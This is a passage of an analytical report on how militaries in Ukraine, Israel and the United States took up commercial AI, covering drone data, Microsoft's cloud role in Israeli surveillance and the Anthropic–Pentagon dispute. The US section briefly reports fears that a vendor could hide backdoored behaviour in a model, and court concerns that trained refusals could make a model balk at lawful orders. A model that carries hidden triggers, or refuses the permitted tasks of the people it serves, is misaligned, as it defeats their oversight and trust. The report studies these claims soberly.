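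Foreign firms then began to gain access to Ukraine's combat data. In June 2026, *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) described plans by the company Enabled Intelligence to train drone AI on 500,000 hours of footage. In September, Ukraine opened a separate platform, Avengers AI Labs, to British companies. Up to 12 of them may train models on 5 million frames, but the data cannot leave the Ukrainian system, according to *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026). This restriction protects the footage but does not settle who owns a model trained on it. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* (2026) notes that public statements about the Dataroom give neither the data rights nor the commercial terms. No particular defeat explains the timing of these releases.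 Ukraine had collected data that other countries wanted and was trading it for their technology.

### Starlink and the attack on Sevastopol

SpaceX sent the first terminals for Starlink, its satellite internet service, within days of the invasion, after a Ukrainian minister appealed to its owner, Elon Musk, on Twitter. The army soon depended on Starlink. In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive-laden drone boats towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, but they lost their Starlink connection before arriving.

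A year later Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk claimed that he had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to extend it. Isaacson accepted this, and CNN and *The Washington Post* corrected their reports, according to Snopes (2023). Isaacson then posted a second correction on Twitter, quoted by Fortune (2023), saying Musk had now told him that the policy against supporting an attack on Crimea was in place before the night of the request.

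Euromaidan Press' *UP* reports that the newspaper Ukrainska Pravda cites witnesses who say Musk did switch the service off. The two versions may differ less than they seem to, because a boat that crossed into an area without coverage would lose its signal even if nobody had switched the service off, and its operators could have believed that someone had cut them off.

Musk said that by agreeing he would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war", according to Fortune (2023). He also said that Starlink's terms of service ruled out offensive military use. Mykhailo Podolyak, a Ukrainian presidential adviser, blamed Musk's "ignorance and big ego" and held him responsible for the deaths of civilians in later missile attacks by the surviving ships. US Senator Elizabeth Warren called for an investigation, and the air force secretary, Frank Kendall, said that the military needed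 assurances before it relied on commercial systems in operations. Musk responded that he would have turned the service on if the US president had directed him to.

The Pentagon had already changed the arrangement by the time of that uproar. SpaceX had asked it in September 2022 to take over the cost of Ukraine's service, and in February 2023 the company said it had limited the use of Starlink to control drones. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine, but it did not publish the terms. Isaacson wrote that SpaceX had given the military control over part of the service so that Musk would no longer have to decide where it worked. The uproar over his book came three months after the Pentagon's announcement, so it cannot have led to the purchase. SpaceX's wish to be paid and its dislike of making such decisions are better explanations.

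A contract like this gives the government the decision but does not determine what it will decide. American officials were also wary of Ukrainian attacks on Crimea in 2022 and might have refused too. The supplier's refusal did not protect the fleet for long. Ukrainian drone boats attacked Sevastopol that October, and boats and missiles later drove most of the larger warships out of the port.

SpaceX could enforce its limit because it runs the satellites. It used the same control in February 2026, when it blocked unregistered terminals that Russian troops had been using, at Ukraine's request. DJI, the Chinese company that makes the most popular small drones, had no such control. It suspended business in both Russia and Ukraine in April 2022 because it did not want its products used in combat. Yet in 2024 Ukraine imported nearly 600,000 light drones from China, many of them through third countries,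 and both armies still fly DJI models. Similarly, an AI developer can cut off access to a model that runs on its own computers, but not to one that a customer has downloaded.

### Fewer tests, and what followed

Quick approval and home assembly left the army with more than 250 drone models of very uneven quality. In December 2024 the government tried to fix this by requiring manufacturers to certify their drones and get expert approval before the army could buy them. OSW found that the new rules delayed deliveries and gave officials more chances to take bribes. Six months later the ministry opened a digital platform through which brigades in important sectors order directly from a few approved manufacturers. The checks remained but no longer delayed each order.

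The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that Ukraine has joined, requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. Few governments publish these reviews, so outsiders cannot tell how closely Ukraine examined its self-guiding drones. Ukrainian law does not define an autonomous weapon. In practice a person still chooses the target, but once the drone has locked on and lost its link, nobody can call it off if a civilian walks up. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 300 metres in about 11 seconds, which leaves little time for a civilian to appear. From two kilometres, the longest lock-on range CSIS gives, it takes more than a minute.

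The next step would be for drones to choose targets without a human. ZIR System, a Ukrainian firm, sells software trained on public images that can recognise infantry, tanks and civilian cars from a kilometre away. The firm is working on drones that would search a set area and attack what they find without a radio link. A recognition error could then kill someone without a pilot having seen the image.

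The best evidence so far of harm to civilians concerns human-piloted drones. In May 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry found that Russian crews had deliberately attacked civilians with drones in and around Kherson, and it called the killings crimes against humanity. The crews could see whom they were attacking, so stricter testing of the drones would not have protected the victims.

The military benefit is large but hard to measure exactly. OSW cites estimates that drones cause 70 to 80 percent of Russian casualties. In early 2024, Watling attributed roughly the same share of casualties on both sides to artillery. Armoured vehicles can rarely cross open ground, and a Ukrainian tank commander interviewed for Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026) keeps his T-72 hidden under netting. Ukraine's defence ministry counted 35,203 Russian soldiers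 killed or seriously wounded in April 2026, when Russia gained 141 square kilometres. The ministry has an incentive to report a high count, and mines and shells caused some of these casualties.

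## Israel after 7 October 2023: the army's demand for commercial AI

On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas broke out of Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took more than 250 hostages. The attack surprised Israel's army and intelligence services, and the government responded with a long air and ground war. Journalists later obtained records of how much AI the army bought from Microsoft before and after the attack. These records are the best published measurements of how a military setback affects demand for commercial AI.

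### How much the army's use rose

In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli army's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level before the 7 October attack. The army bought OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The AP took the figure from internal company data, and it interviewed six current and former members of the army and 14 current and former employees of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*, published in January 2025 by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine, gave figures from leaked records of the defence ministry and Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary.

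| What the records counted | Compared with | Rise | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use, October 2023 | The month before the war | 7 times | +972 Magazine |
| AI use, March 2024 | The month before the war | 64 times | +972 Magazine |
| AI use, March 2024 | Around the week before the attack | Nearly 200 times | Associated Press |
| GPT-4 use since October 2023 | The period before the war | 20 times | +972 Magazine |
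| Server use, first two months of the war | Before the attack | Almost two-thirds more | Associated Press |
| Monthly storage use, first six months | The four months before | 60 percent more | +972 Magazine |
| Data stored, July 2024 | Before the attack | Doubled, to 13.6 petabytes | Associated Press |

The two figures for March 2024 differ by a factor of three, probably because they use different baselines. The AP's baseline may be unusually low because the week before the attack was the Jewish holiday of Sukkot, when many Israelis are off work.

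Both baselines are small. The army had started buying GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, only in August 2023, and customers everywhere were taking up language models at the time. Separating out the war's effect would require the same figures for a similar customer at peace, which nobody has published. The army's use of storage and servers, which was already heavy, is a better guide to how much the war added. It rose by 60 to 100 percent. But general enthusiasm for language models can hardly explain a sevenfold jump in AI use in the month of the attack.

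The records contain much less detail about how the army used these services. Translation made up about half of its AI consumption in the first year of the war and GPT-4 about a quarter. The rest included speech-to-text and document analysis tools. Buyers of Azure services included the air force unit that manages the target database and the army's legal corps. About a third of the AI and cloud purchases were for systems cut off from the internet, which suggests intelligence or combat work but does not prove it. Usage figures also cannot show whether the services helped the army fight better.

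### Why the army went to civilian firms

Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who commanded the army's central computing unit, gave the most direct explanation of why the army turned to commercial technology at a conference in July 2024. She said the army's own systems were overwhelmed when the ground invasion began in late October 2023, so it decided to go "outside, to the civilian world". The immediate cause was therefore a shortage of computing power created by the army's own offensive, much as the long bombardments of 1915 worsened Britain's shortage of shells.

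After the attack, the army could quickly expand its use of commercial technology, mostly by ordering more from existing suppliers. In 2021 the defence ministry had signed a three-year, $133 million contract with Microsoft, which made it the company's second-largest military customer after the United States. That same year, Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to move Israeli government systems to the cloud. Between October 2023 and June 2024, the ministry spent $10 million on 19,000 hours of help from Microsoft's engineers. About two weeks after the attack, Microsoft received a request from a base used by Unit 8200, Israel's main signals intelligence unit, to postpone planned maintenance for the rest of the year on the grounds that an interruption could affect "life-saving systems".

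Google also responded to urgent requests. According to The Washington Post's *Google rushed to sell AI tools to Israel’s military after Hamas attack*, which draws on internal documents, Google employees worked from the early weeks of the war to give the army access to the company's latest AI. One employee in the cloud division, according to Middle East Eye's summary of the report, escalated requests from Israel's defence ministry for more of Vertex, Google's service for building and running AI models. Google was competing with Amazon for this business while publicly playing down its military work.

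The companies wanted the sales, so Israel did not need to compel them. OpenAI's rules did little to stop the army, which bought GPT-4 through Microsoft for about five months before OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in January 2024.

### Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli army built its target-recommendation systems itself, and no public evidence shows that they run on GPT-4 or any other commercial language model. In December 2024 The Washington Post reported that Unit 8200's leaders had considered hiring contractors such as Palantir but chose to write their own software.

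Gospel, which the army launched in early 2021, mainly suggests places to attack. It combines the results of hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite pictures and social media. One of them looks for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging of rocket pits. Gospel produces the coordinates of a suspected tunnel or launcher. An analyst then examines the suggestion, and a senior officer decides whether to add it to the "target bank", the list from which the army plans its strikes.

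Lavender suggests people as targets, giving each person a score from 0 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to a militant group. The score rises if, for example, someone shares a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changes address and phone number.

The army valued Gospel mainly for its speed. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that Gospel produced 100 a day. After the attack the army bombed so intensively that it ran low on targets, and it used Gospel to find more. On 2 November 2023 the army announced that Gospel had helped it hit 12,000 targets, or about 460 a day.

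These systems fit Rosen's theory that lasting change depends on senior officers who already have an idea. Yossi Sariel, who took command of Unit 8200 in 2021, had written a book arguing that AI could remove the "human bottleneck" in choosing targets, and Kohavi supported him. Their project was already under way when the setback greatly expanded its use.

The emphasis on technology may even have helped to cause the setback. Under Sariel and other intelligence leaders the unit cut Arabic specialists, and by October 2023 about 60 percent of its staff worked in engineering and technical jobs, twice the share a decade earlier. Two former senior commanders told the Post that this emphasis was a significant reason for the surprise. An analyst who had found Hamas's plans for the attack could not get a meeting with the unit's leaders in time. The commanders may have held grudges, and intelligence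 services missed surprise attacks long before AI. Still, the unit gave up older skills to develop a promising new one, as Kuo's theory would predict.

### How much did humans check?

Before the war, analysts had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to approve it. Two people told the Post that at the start of the war the army began requiring only one piece of human intelligence, instead of two, to confirm a Lavender prediction. A soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without any confirmation.

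Sources for Yuval Abraham's +972 investigation, excerpted by Longreads (2024), said that officers often acted as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender system had marked, mainly to check that the target was male. They also put the system's error rate at 10 percent, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024).

The army denies that machines choose whom to kill. It says the output is only advisory, that analysts examine each target independently with high-ranking officers, and that the tools have often reduced civilian casualties. An intelligence official told the Post that every recommendation needs an officer's approval.

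Much of the army's account is compatible with what the soldiers described, because an officer can sign off a target in 20 seconds. The two sides disagree mostly about how thorough the check was. RUSI noted that the army's account does not explain what happens when the machine and the analyst disagree, and that careful cross-checking would use up some of the time the machine saves. The soldiers are anonymous, and their experience may not be typical, but two news organisations found people who described the same loosening of the rules in the first weeks.

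The army also appears to have accepted more civilian deaths per strike, a limit set by commanders and not by the software. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the army, said that in 2014 the limit was one civilian for a senior militant. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony, said that in the Gaza war it was about 15 for a junior one. Software made estimates of how many civilians were present quicker but cruder. One soldier described a tool that estimated the number of people in a district from mobile phones and divided it by the number who normally lived there. It marked a building green if the result was 25 percent or less. The tool missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had died.

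Commercial AI may also have contributed to targeting errors, because it shares data with the army's own targeting systems. An intelligence officer told the AP that the army used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, which it could cross-check with those systems. He said he had seen targeting mistakes that came from bad machine translation. In one case the software confused the Arabic word for the grip of a rocket launcher with the identical word for "payment", and the person checking the translation at first missed the error. The AP's account does not establish which company's software made the mistake.

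Outsiders usually cannot trace a death to a particular system. In November 2023 an Israeli strike on a car in southern Lebanon killed three sisters, aged 10, 12 and 14, and their grandmother. An Israeli officer thought that AI had probably picked out a house and that people had then decided to strike. The army denied using AI during the strike but would not say whether AI had helped select the target.

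### Microsoft's rules and its first review

The defence ministry had agreed to Microsoft's standard terms, which require human oversight of AI and forbid mass surveillance of civilians and uses that harm people unlawfully. In the first weeks after the attack, Microsoft also gave the Israeli government emergency help, beyond its normal contracts, to find hostages (Microsoft, 2025). The company says it approved some requests and refused others, so it kept some control even when the pressure was greatest.

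Employees objected to the sales. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 people over a sit-in against its work for Israel. That October Microsoft fired two employees who had helped organise a vigil for Palestinians at its headquarters. Protests continued, and in May 2025 a Microsoft engineer interrupted a speech by the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

That month Microsoft published the result of a review by its own staff and an unnamed outside firm. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees, read documents, and found no evidence that the army had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people or had broken Microsoft's terms. But Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what Israel did on clouds run by other companies. It had also promised customers not to look at their data, even on its own machines. The review was therefore only weak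 evidence that the army had not misused Microsoft's products.

Other cloud arrangements may allow even less oversight. Emaan Haseem, one of the engineers Google fired, had helped test a "sovereign cloud" that Google could not access or track. She later learned from news reports that the company was building one for Israel. Google did not answer the AP's questions about it.

### The stored phone calls

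On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, while Azure let it keep those of almost everyone in Gaza and the West Bank. People on the project spoke of storing "a million calls an hour". By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equal to about 200 million hours of audio, though Unit 8200 may have owned only part of it.

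Here too the demand came before the setback. Sariel had wanted to watch the whole population since a wave of stabbings in 2015. He met Nadella in late 2021, and engineers from both sides were building the system by early 2022. An intelligence officer said enthusiasm for the system grew after October 2023, when the army realised it would control Gaza for a long time. Three intelligence sources said the army had used the recordings to plan air strikes in Gaza. Several sources also said the system had saved Israeli lives by catching people who talked about planning attacks.

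Microsoft said it had never known of the surveillance and that its work with Unit 8200 concerned cybersecurity. The army denied having worked with Microsoft on storing or processing data, but Microsoft's second review found evidence that contradicted this.

### A limit that worked late and in part

Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling on 15 August to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore switched off some of the ministry's subscriptions. Smith's announcement came almost two years after the attack and about two weeks before a ceasefire took effect in Gaza.

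Microsoft acted late because it depended on evidence from outside. Its reviewers read only the company's own financial records, documents and messages. Smith thanked The Guardian because the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not see because of its privacy promises. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, by the Institute for Human Rights and Business, concludes that journalism and the legal review triggered the decision, rather than criticism or whistleblowing by staff. That distinction is too sharp, because the journalists relied on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with people inside the company. Employees who leaked documents seem to have achieved more than those who protested, though the protests may have made the leaks harder to ignore.

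Microsoft's terms already prohibited mass surveillance, so once it had the evidence, it could present its decision to stop the use as enforcing a contract and avoid taking a position on the war. Because the data sat on its own servers, Microsoft could have stopped the use itself at any time, as SpaceX could with Starlink, but it had agreed not to look for such use.

The customer was also a foreign government, so it did not have the power over an American company that Washington has through the Defense Production Act. Microsoft did risk losing money, since in 2023 it had expected the partnership with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

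Israel also had other suppliers, which made Microsoft's withdrawal less effective. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, press reports at the time indicated that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. Data Center Dynamics had reported in 2024 that the army was already keeping surveillance data from Gaza with Amazon. EFF, an American digital-rights group, wrote that Amazon had not acknowledged its request for information. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that the Nimbus contract forbids Google and Amazon from cutting off the Israeli government, even if it breaks their terms of service. The withdrawal probably ended Microsoft's part in storing the calls but did not end the surveillance.

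### What changed in 2026

Microsoft's general manager in Israel, Alon Haimovich, left in 2026 along with other senior staff, and the company put its Israeli subsidiary under Microsoft France. On 7 May, shortly before the first reports of his departure, EFF and four other groups asked Microsoft to publish its findings and suspend business linked to serious abuses.

In June Microsoft closed the inquiry with the same findings as in September 2025. It promised to review national security contracts more strictly before signing them and to look at how it handles employees' security clearances in some countries. An employee with a clearance may be unable to tell head office what a customer is doing. Employees can now also anonymously report concerns about how customers use its technology. The Decoder pointed out that nobody had examined the stored data and that the report did not mention the departures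 in Israel.

The defence ministry is still a Microsoft customer for software, cloud services and AI, including translation. In December 2025, Microsoft's shareholders rejected a proposal to make the company assess how well its human rights checks work, according to Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy*.

Microsoft now faces more legal pressure in Europe and the United States. On 7 December 2026 a coalition of legal and human rights groups sent it a second warning that its remaining contracts probably contribute to violations of international law, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026). The same day, i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026) reported that two groups had filed a complaint in the Netherlands, citing a whistleblower's evidence about an Israeli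 government app that Palestinians use. Israel's justice ministry had warned in 2022 that European laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel.

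## The United States, 2026: Anthropic, the Pentagon and the Iran war

Israel's army bought far more commercial AI after a setback, but the Pentagon made its main demand on Anthropic in autumn 2025, months before the United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026.

Anthropic and the Pentagon had worked together well until autumn 2025. American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million. The main source for what followed is the August 2026 ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, one of the company's two lawsuits.

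### The two limits

The dispute grew out of a plan to offer Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them. Its terms for the Pentagon were already looser than its commercial ones, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It insisted on keeping two limits, the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In its September opinion, the federal appeals court in Washington gave an example of autonomous warfare in which a model identifies a target, decides that it meets the criteria for attack and launches the strike on its own.

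Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the limits in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law does not address. In his public statement of 26 February, he gave the example of records of Americans' movements and web browsing, which the government can buy without a warrant. A model could combine millions of these records, more than any team of analysts could read, into a picture of each person's life. Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

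Anthropic presented its case against autonomous weapons as a judgement about what AI can do today, so better models would weaken it. Its case against mass surveillance would grow stronger as models improved, and only a new law could resolve it. The company also objected on moral grounds, telling the court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose" of its founding.

Both limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. If the military had broken the terms, the company would probably have learned of it from the press, as Microsoft did in Israel. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it found the terms unacceptable.

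### From the January memorandum to the ban

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that required an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", the strategy set out the department's approach to AI. Hegseth also argued in it that moving too slowly was more dangerous than using imperfectly aligned models, which do not always do what people intend. A state that fears losing a race reasons this way whether or not it has lost a battle. Six days before he issued the strategy, American forces had achieved a clear military success by raiding Caracas and capturing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

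The raid seems to have worsened the quarrel. Press reports in February said the military had used Claude in the raid through Palantir's software, and that someone at Anthropic had asked Palantir about this. Michael later complained, apparently about the same episode, that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Lin noted that the record does not show whether the executive was worried about the law, ethics or Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use.

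On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The threats contradicted each other, since they treated Anthropic as both a danger to the department and essential to it.

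Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. At 3:47 the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. The United States attacked Iran on 28 February.

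The war therefore cannot explain the demand, but it might help to explain the deadline. American warships and aircraft had been gathering in the Middle East for weeks, and Hegseth presumably knew that an attack was close. However, nothing in Lin's ruling suggests that he wanted to use Claude in Iran for anything Anthropic's terms forbade, and the approaching war also gave him a reason to postpone a quarrel with a supplier. Lin thought officials were punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public. Amodei had published a long essay in January on the dangers of AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he discussed them with *The New York Times* on 12 February.

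Michael went on negotiating after the ban. On 2 March he called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" in a four-page memorandum, and Hegseth made the designation formal the next day. On the morning of 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon mainly argued that Anthropic should not decide how the armed forces use AI. It said that Congress, the courts and the chain of command already limit what the military may do, and that voters can remove the politicians in charge but did not elect Anthropic. If every supplier added its own rules, commanders would also have to remember which lawful tasks each model could do. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Arms makers normally have no such power, and the maker of a missile, for example,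 has no say in its targets.

Amodei accepted much of this. His objection to autonomous weapons resembles a manufacturer's warning about what its product cannot safely do, which an army would be unwise to ignore. His objection to surveillance is harder to defend that way, because it assumes the law is inadequate, and in a democracy Congress is supposed to fix inadequate laws. But a company may decline work it thinks is wrong, in which case the Pentagon may buy from someone else.

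Michael was more concerned that Claude might fail in battle. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If his account is right, the suggestion was naive, because no commander could wait for such a call during a missile attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other part in operational decisions. The executive's question about the earlier operation pointed to a more general problem. A contractual limit helps planners only if both sides agree on what it covers, and "mass surveillance" has no settled legal definition.

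In his memorandum, Michael went further, warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war if it thought the military had crossed one of its lines. Anthropic replied that the Pentagon's version does not change after delivery and that the company cannot access it. To alter the model, Anthropic said, it would have to train a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers would test before installing. The government offered no evidence against this account. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his second declaration a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk in updates.

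The remaining worry was that Anthropic might secretly plant harmful behaviour in a future version of Claude. This is possible with any large model, including those from OpenAI, Google and xAI, because nobody can work out from a model's parameters what it will do in every situation, and tests can miss behaviour that only a rare input triggers. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind, so its remaining argument was that it did not trust the company. That was a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weak reason to apply a label designed for saboteurs to a company that had offered to leave.

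### What the war changed

In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. In the meantime the military kept using Claude inside Maven, its targeting system, while bombing Iran, even though the Pentagon had just called Claude a threat to national security. The Treasury, the State Department and other civilian agencies had less at stake and began dropping Claude within days.

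The Pentagon could do without Claude because rival developers were willing to replace it. Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in a 27 February memo to staff that soon leaked. Later in the year, Vincent reported that the Pentagon was poised to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, somewhat later than the original six-month timeline. Anthropic's refusal caused the Pentagon some disruption and delay but did not deprive it of frontier AI.

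The war did produce a shortage of weapons, because American forces fired interceptors and long-range missiles much faster than factories could replace them. CSIS estimates that by the April ceasefire they had used about half or more of their Patriot and THAAD interceptors, which shoot down ballistic missiles. The Jerusalem Post reported that Trump invoked the Defense Production Act on 11 June over limited munitions capacity. If he and his advisers thought the shortage threatened the war effort, it counts as a setback. But it came more than six months after the demand on Anthropic, and the government's response concerned weapons factories. Nobody in the administration appears to have argued that unrestricted AI would make up for missing interceptors, whereas Ukraine's leaders had argued that drones could help make up for missing shells.

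On the first day of the war a strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guards naval base and had once been part of it. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cited American officials and blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Senate Democrats wrote to Hegseth in March demanding an investigation and asking what part AI had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

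Little is certain about AI's role. Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and it reportedly used Claude at the time. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. It is plausible that he did not know, because Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude.

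If the military's records still listed the building as part of the base, an analyst working without AI could have made the same mistake. AI might still have contributed by producing targets faster than people could check them, as soldiers said had happened in Gaza. Public evidence does not settle whether it did, and the Pentagon's own investigation is most likely to provide an answer. If a person approved the target, Anthropic's two limits, on autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans, would not have prevented the strike.

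### The April order

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts. In San Francisco, it challenged the designation under a 2011 defense law before Lin, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 26 March she blocked all three while the case continued. Anthropic challenged the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, in the federal appeals court in Washington, the only court that can review decisions under that Act.

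The appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the 2018 designation. The judges did not decide whether it was lawful, and they called Anthropic's challenge substantial. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the harm of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained vital AI during a war. As evidence that the Pentagon considered unrestricted models essential, they quoted Hegseth's January memorandum, a prewar policy that carried more weight in court because the war had begun.

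The order came the day after Trump announced a two-week ceasefire. The judges did not ask whether the United States was winning or losing, and they would presumably have written much the same order after a string of victories. A wartime court may therefore defer to the government even without a setback.

The judges also questioned how badly Anthropic was suffering, since its app had risen to second place in Apple's App Store after the refusal. But more than a hundred corporate customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the ban. Anthropic estimated that if the measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its defense-related revenue and billions of dollars in 2026. Unlike Diamond, whose Newark plant depended on a raw material that the government controlled, Anthropic had enough other customers to survive a refusal.

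### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. On 25 September, the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Both cases challenged decisions that the same officials had made in the same week.

| | Lin, 27 August | Appeals court majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 2011 defense law | 2018 supply chain Act |
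| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Anthropic's limits | Open contract terms, so not sabotage | A reason to doubt that Claude would work when needed |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Warning to Anthropic | Required in advance, and no emergency excused its absence | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |
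| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Designation stands |

The wording of the laws explains part of the difference. The 2011 law addresses the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin thought that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or insisting on its terms. The 2018 Act covers "any person", so it applies more easily to a friendly American company. But that person must still be one who may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design, and the majority had to fit openly stated restrictions into that list. According to *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026), the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own statements about the law pointed to different threats.

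The judges also saw the facts differently. Lin treated the two disputed limits as written promises that Anthropic could not enforce. The majority looked at Claude itself, noting that Anthropic trains it to refuse some tasks, such as making biological weapons, and to follow a set of principles. It added that such restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

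The majority had a point, because a model trained on broad principles may refuse an unusual order that no contract mentions, and a refusal in combat could lead to deaths. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". But the best-known refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial Claude, and Lin noted that Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Other developers also train their models to refuse some requests, so the argument applies to them too. Accepting "all lawful uses" would not have removed the trained behaviour, because that term changes only the contract.

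The courts' views of the government's motive are the hardest to reconcile. The appeals court majority held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because the company favoured regulating AI. That is a natural explanation for the Pentagon's decision to stop buying Claude, but a much weaker one for why Hegseth tried to stop defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, or why Trump's ban covered agencies with no military role. The appeals court was not reviewing those measures.

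Lin relied heavily on what officials had said and when. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael's memorandum attributed the growing risk partly to the company's hostility in the press. Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, prepared the risk assessment one business day after Hegseth had announced its conclusion. The Pentagon's rules assign such assessments to the under secretary for intelligence. At the hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The lawyer would not answer yes or no. The government's work with Anthropic on its Mythos model that spring also made it harder to believe that officials considered the company a saboteur.

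Lin rejected one of Anthropic's larger claims, that Trump had no constitutional power to order the government-wide ban. The claim drew on the 1952 steel ruling, which helps a company much less when a president tells agencies to stop buying from it than when he seizes its property. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon could still choose its AI supplier, so her ruling could not force it to accept Claude with the two limits attached.

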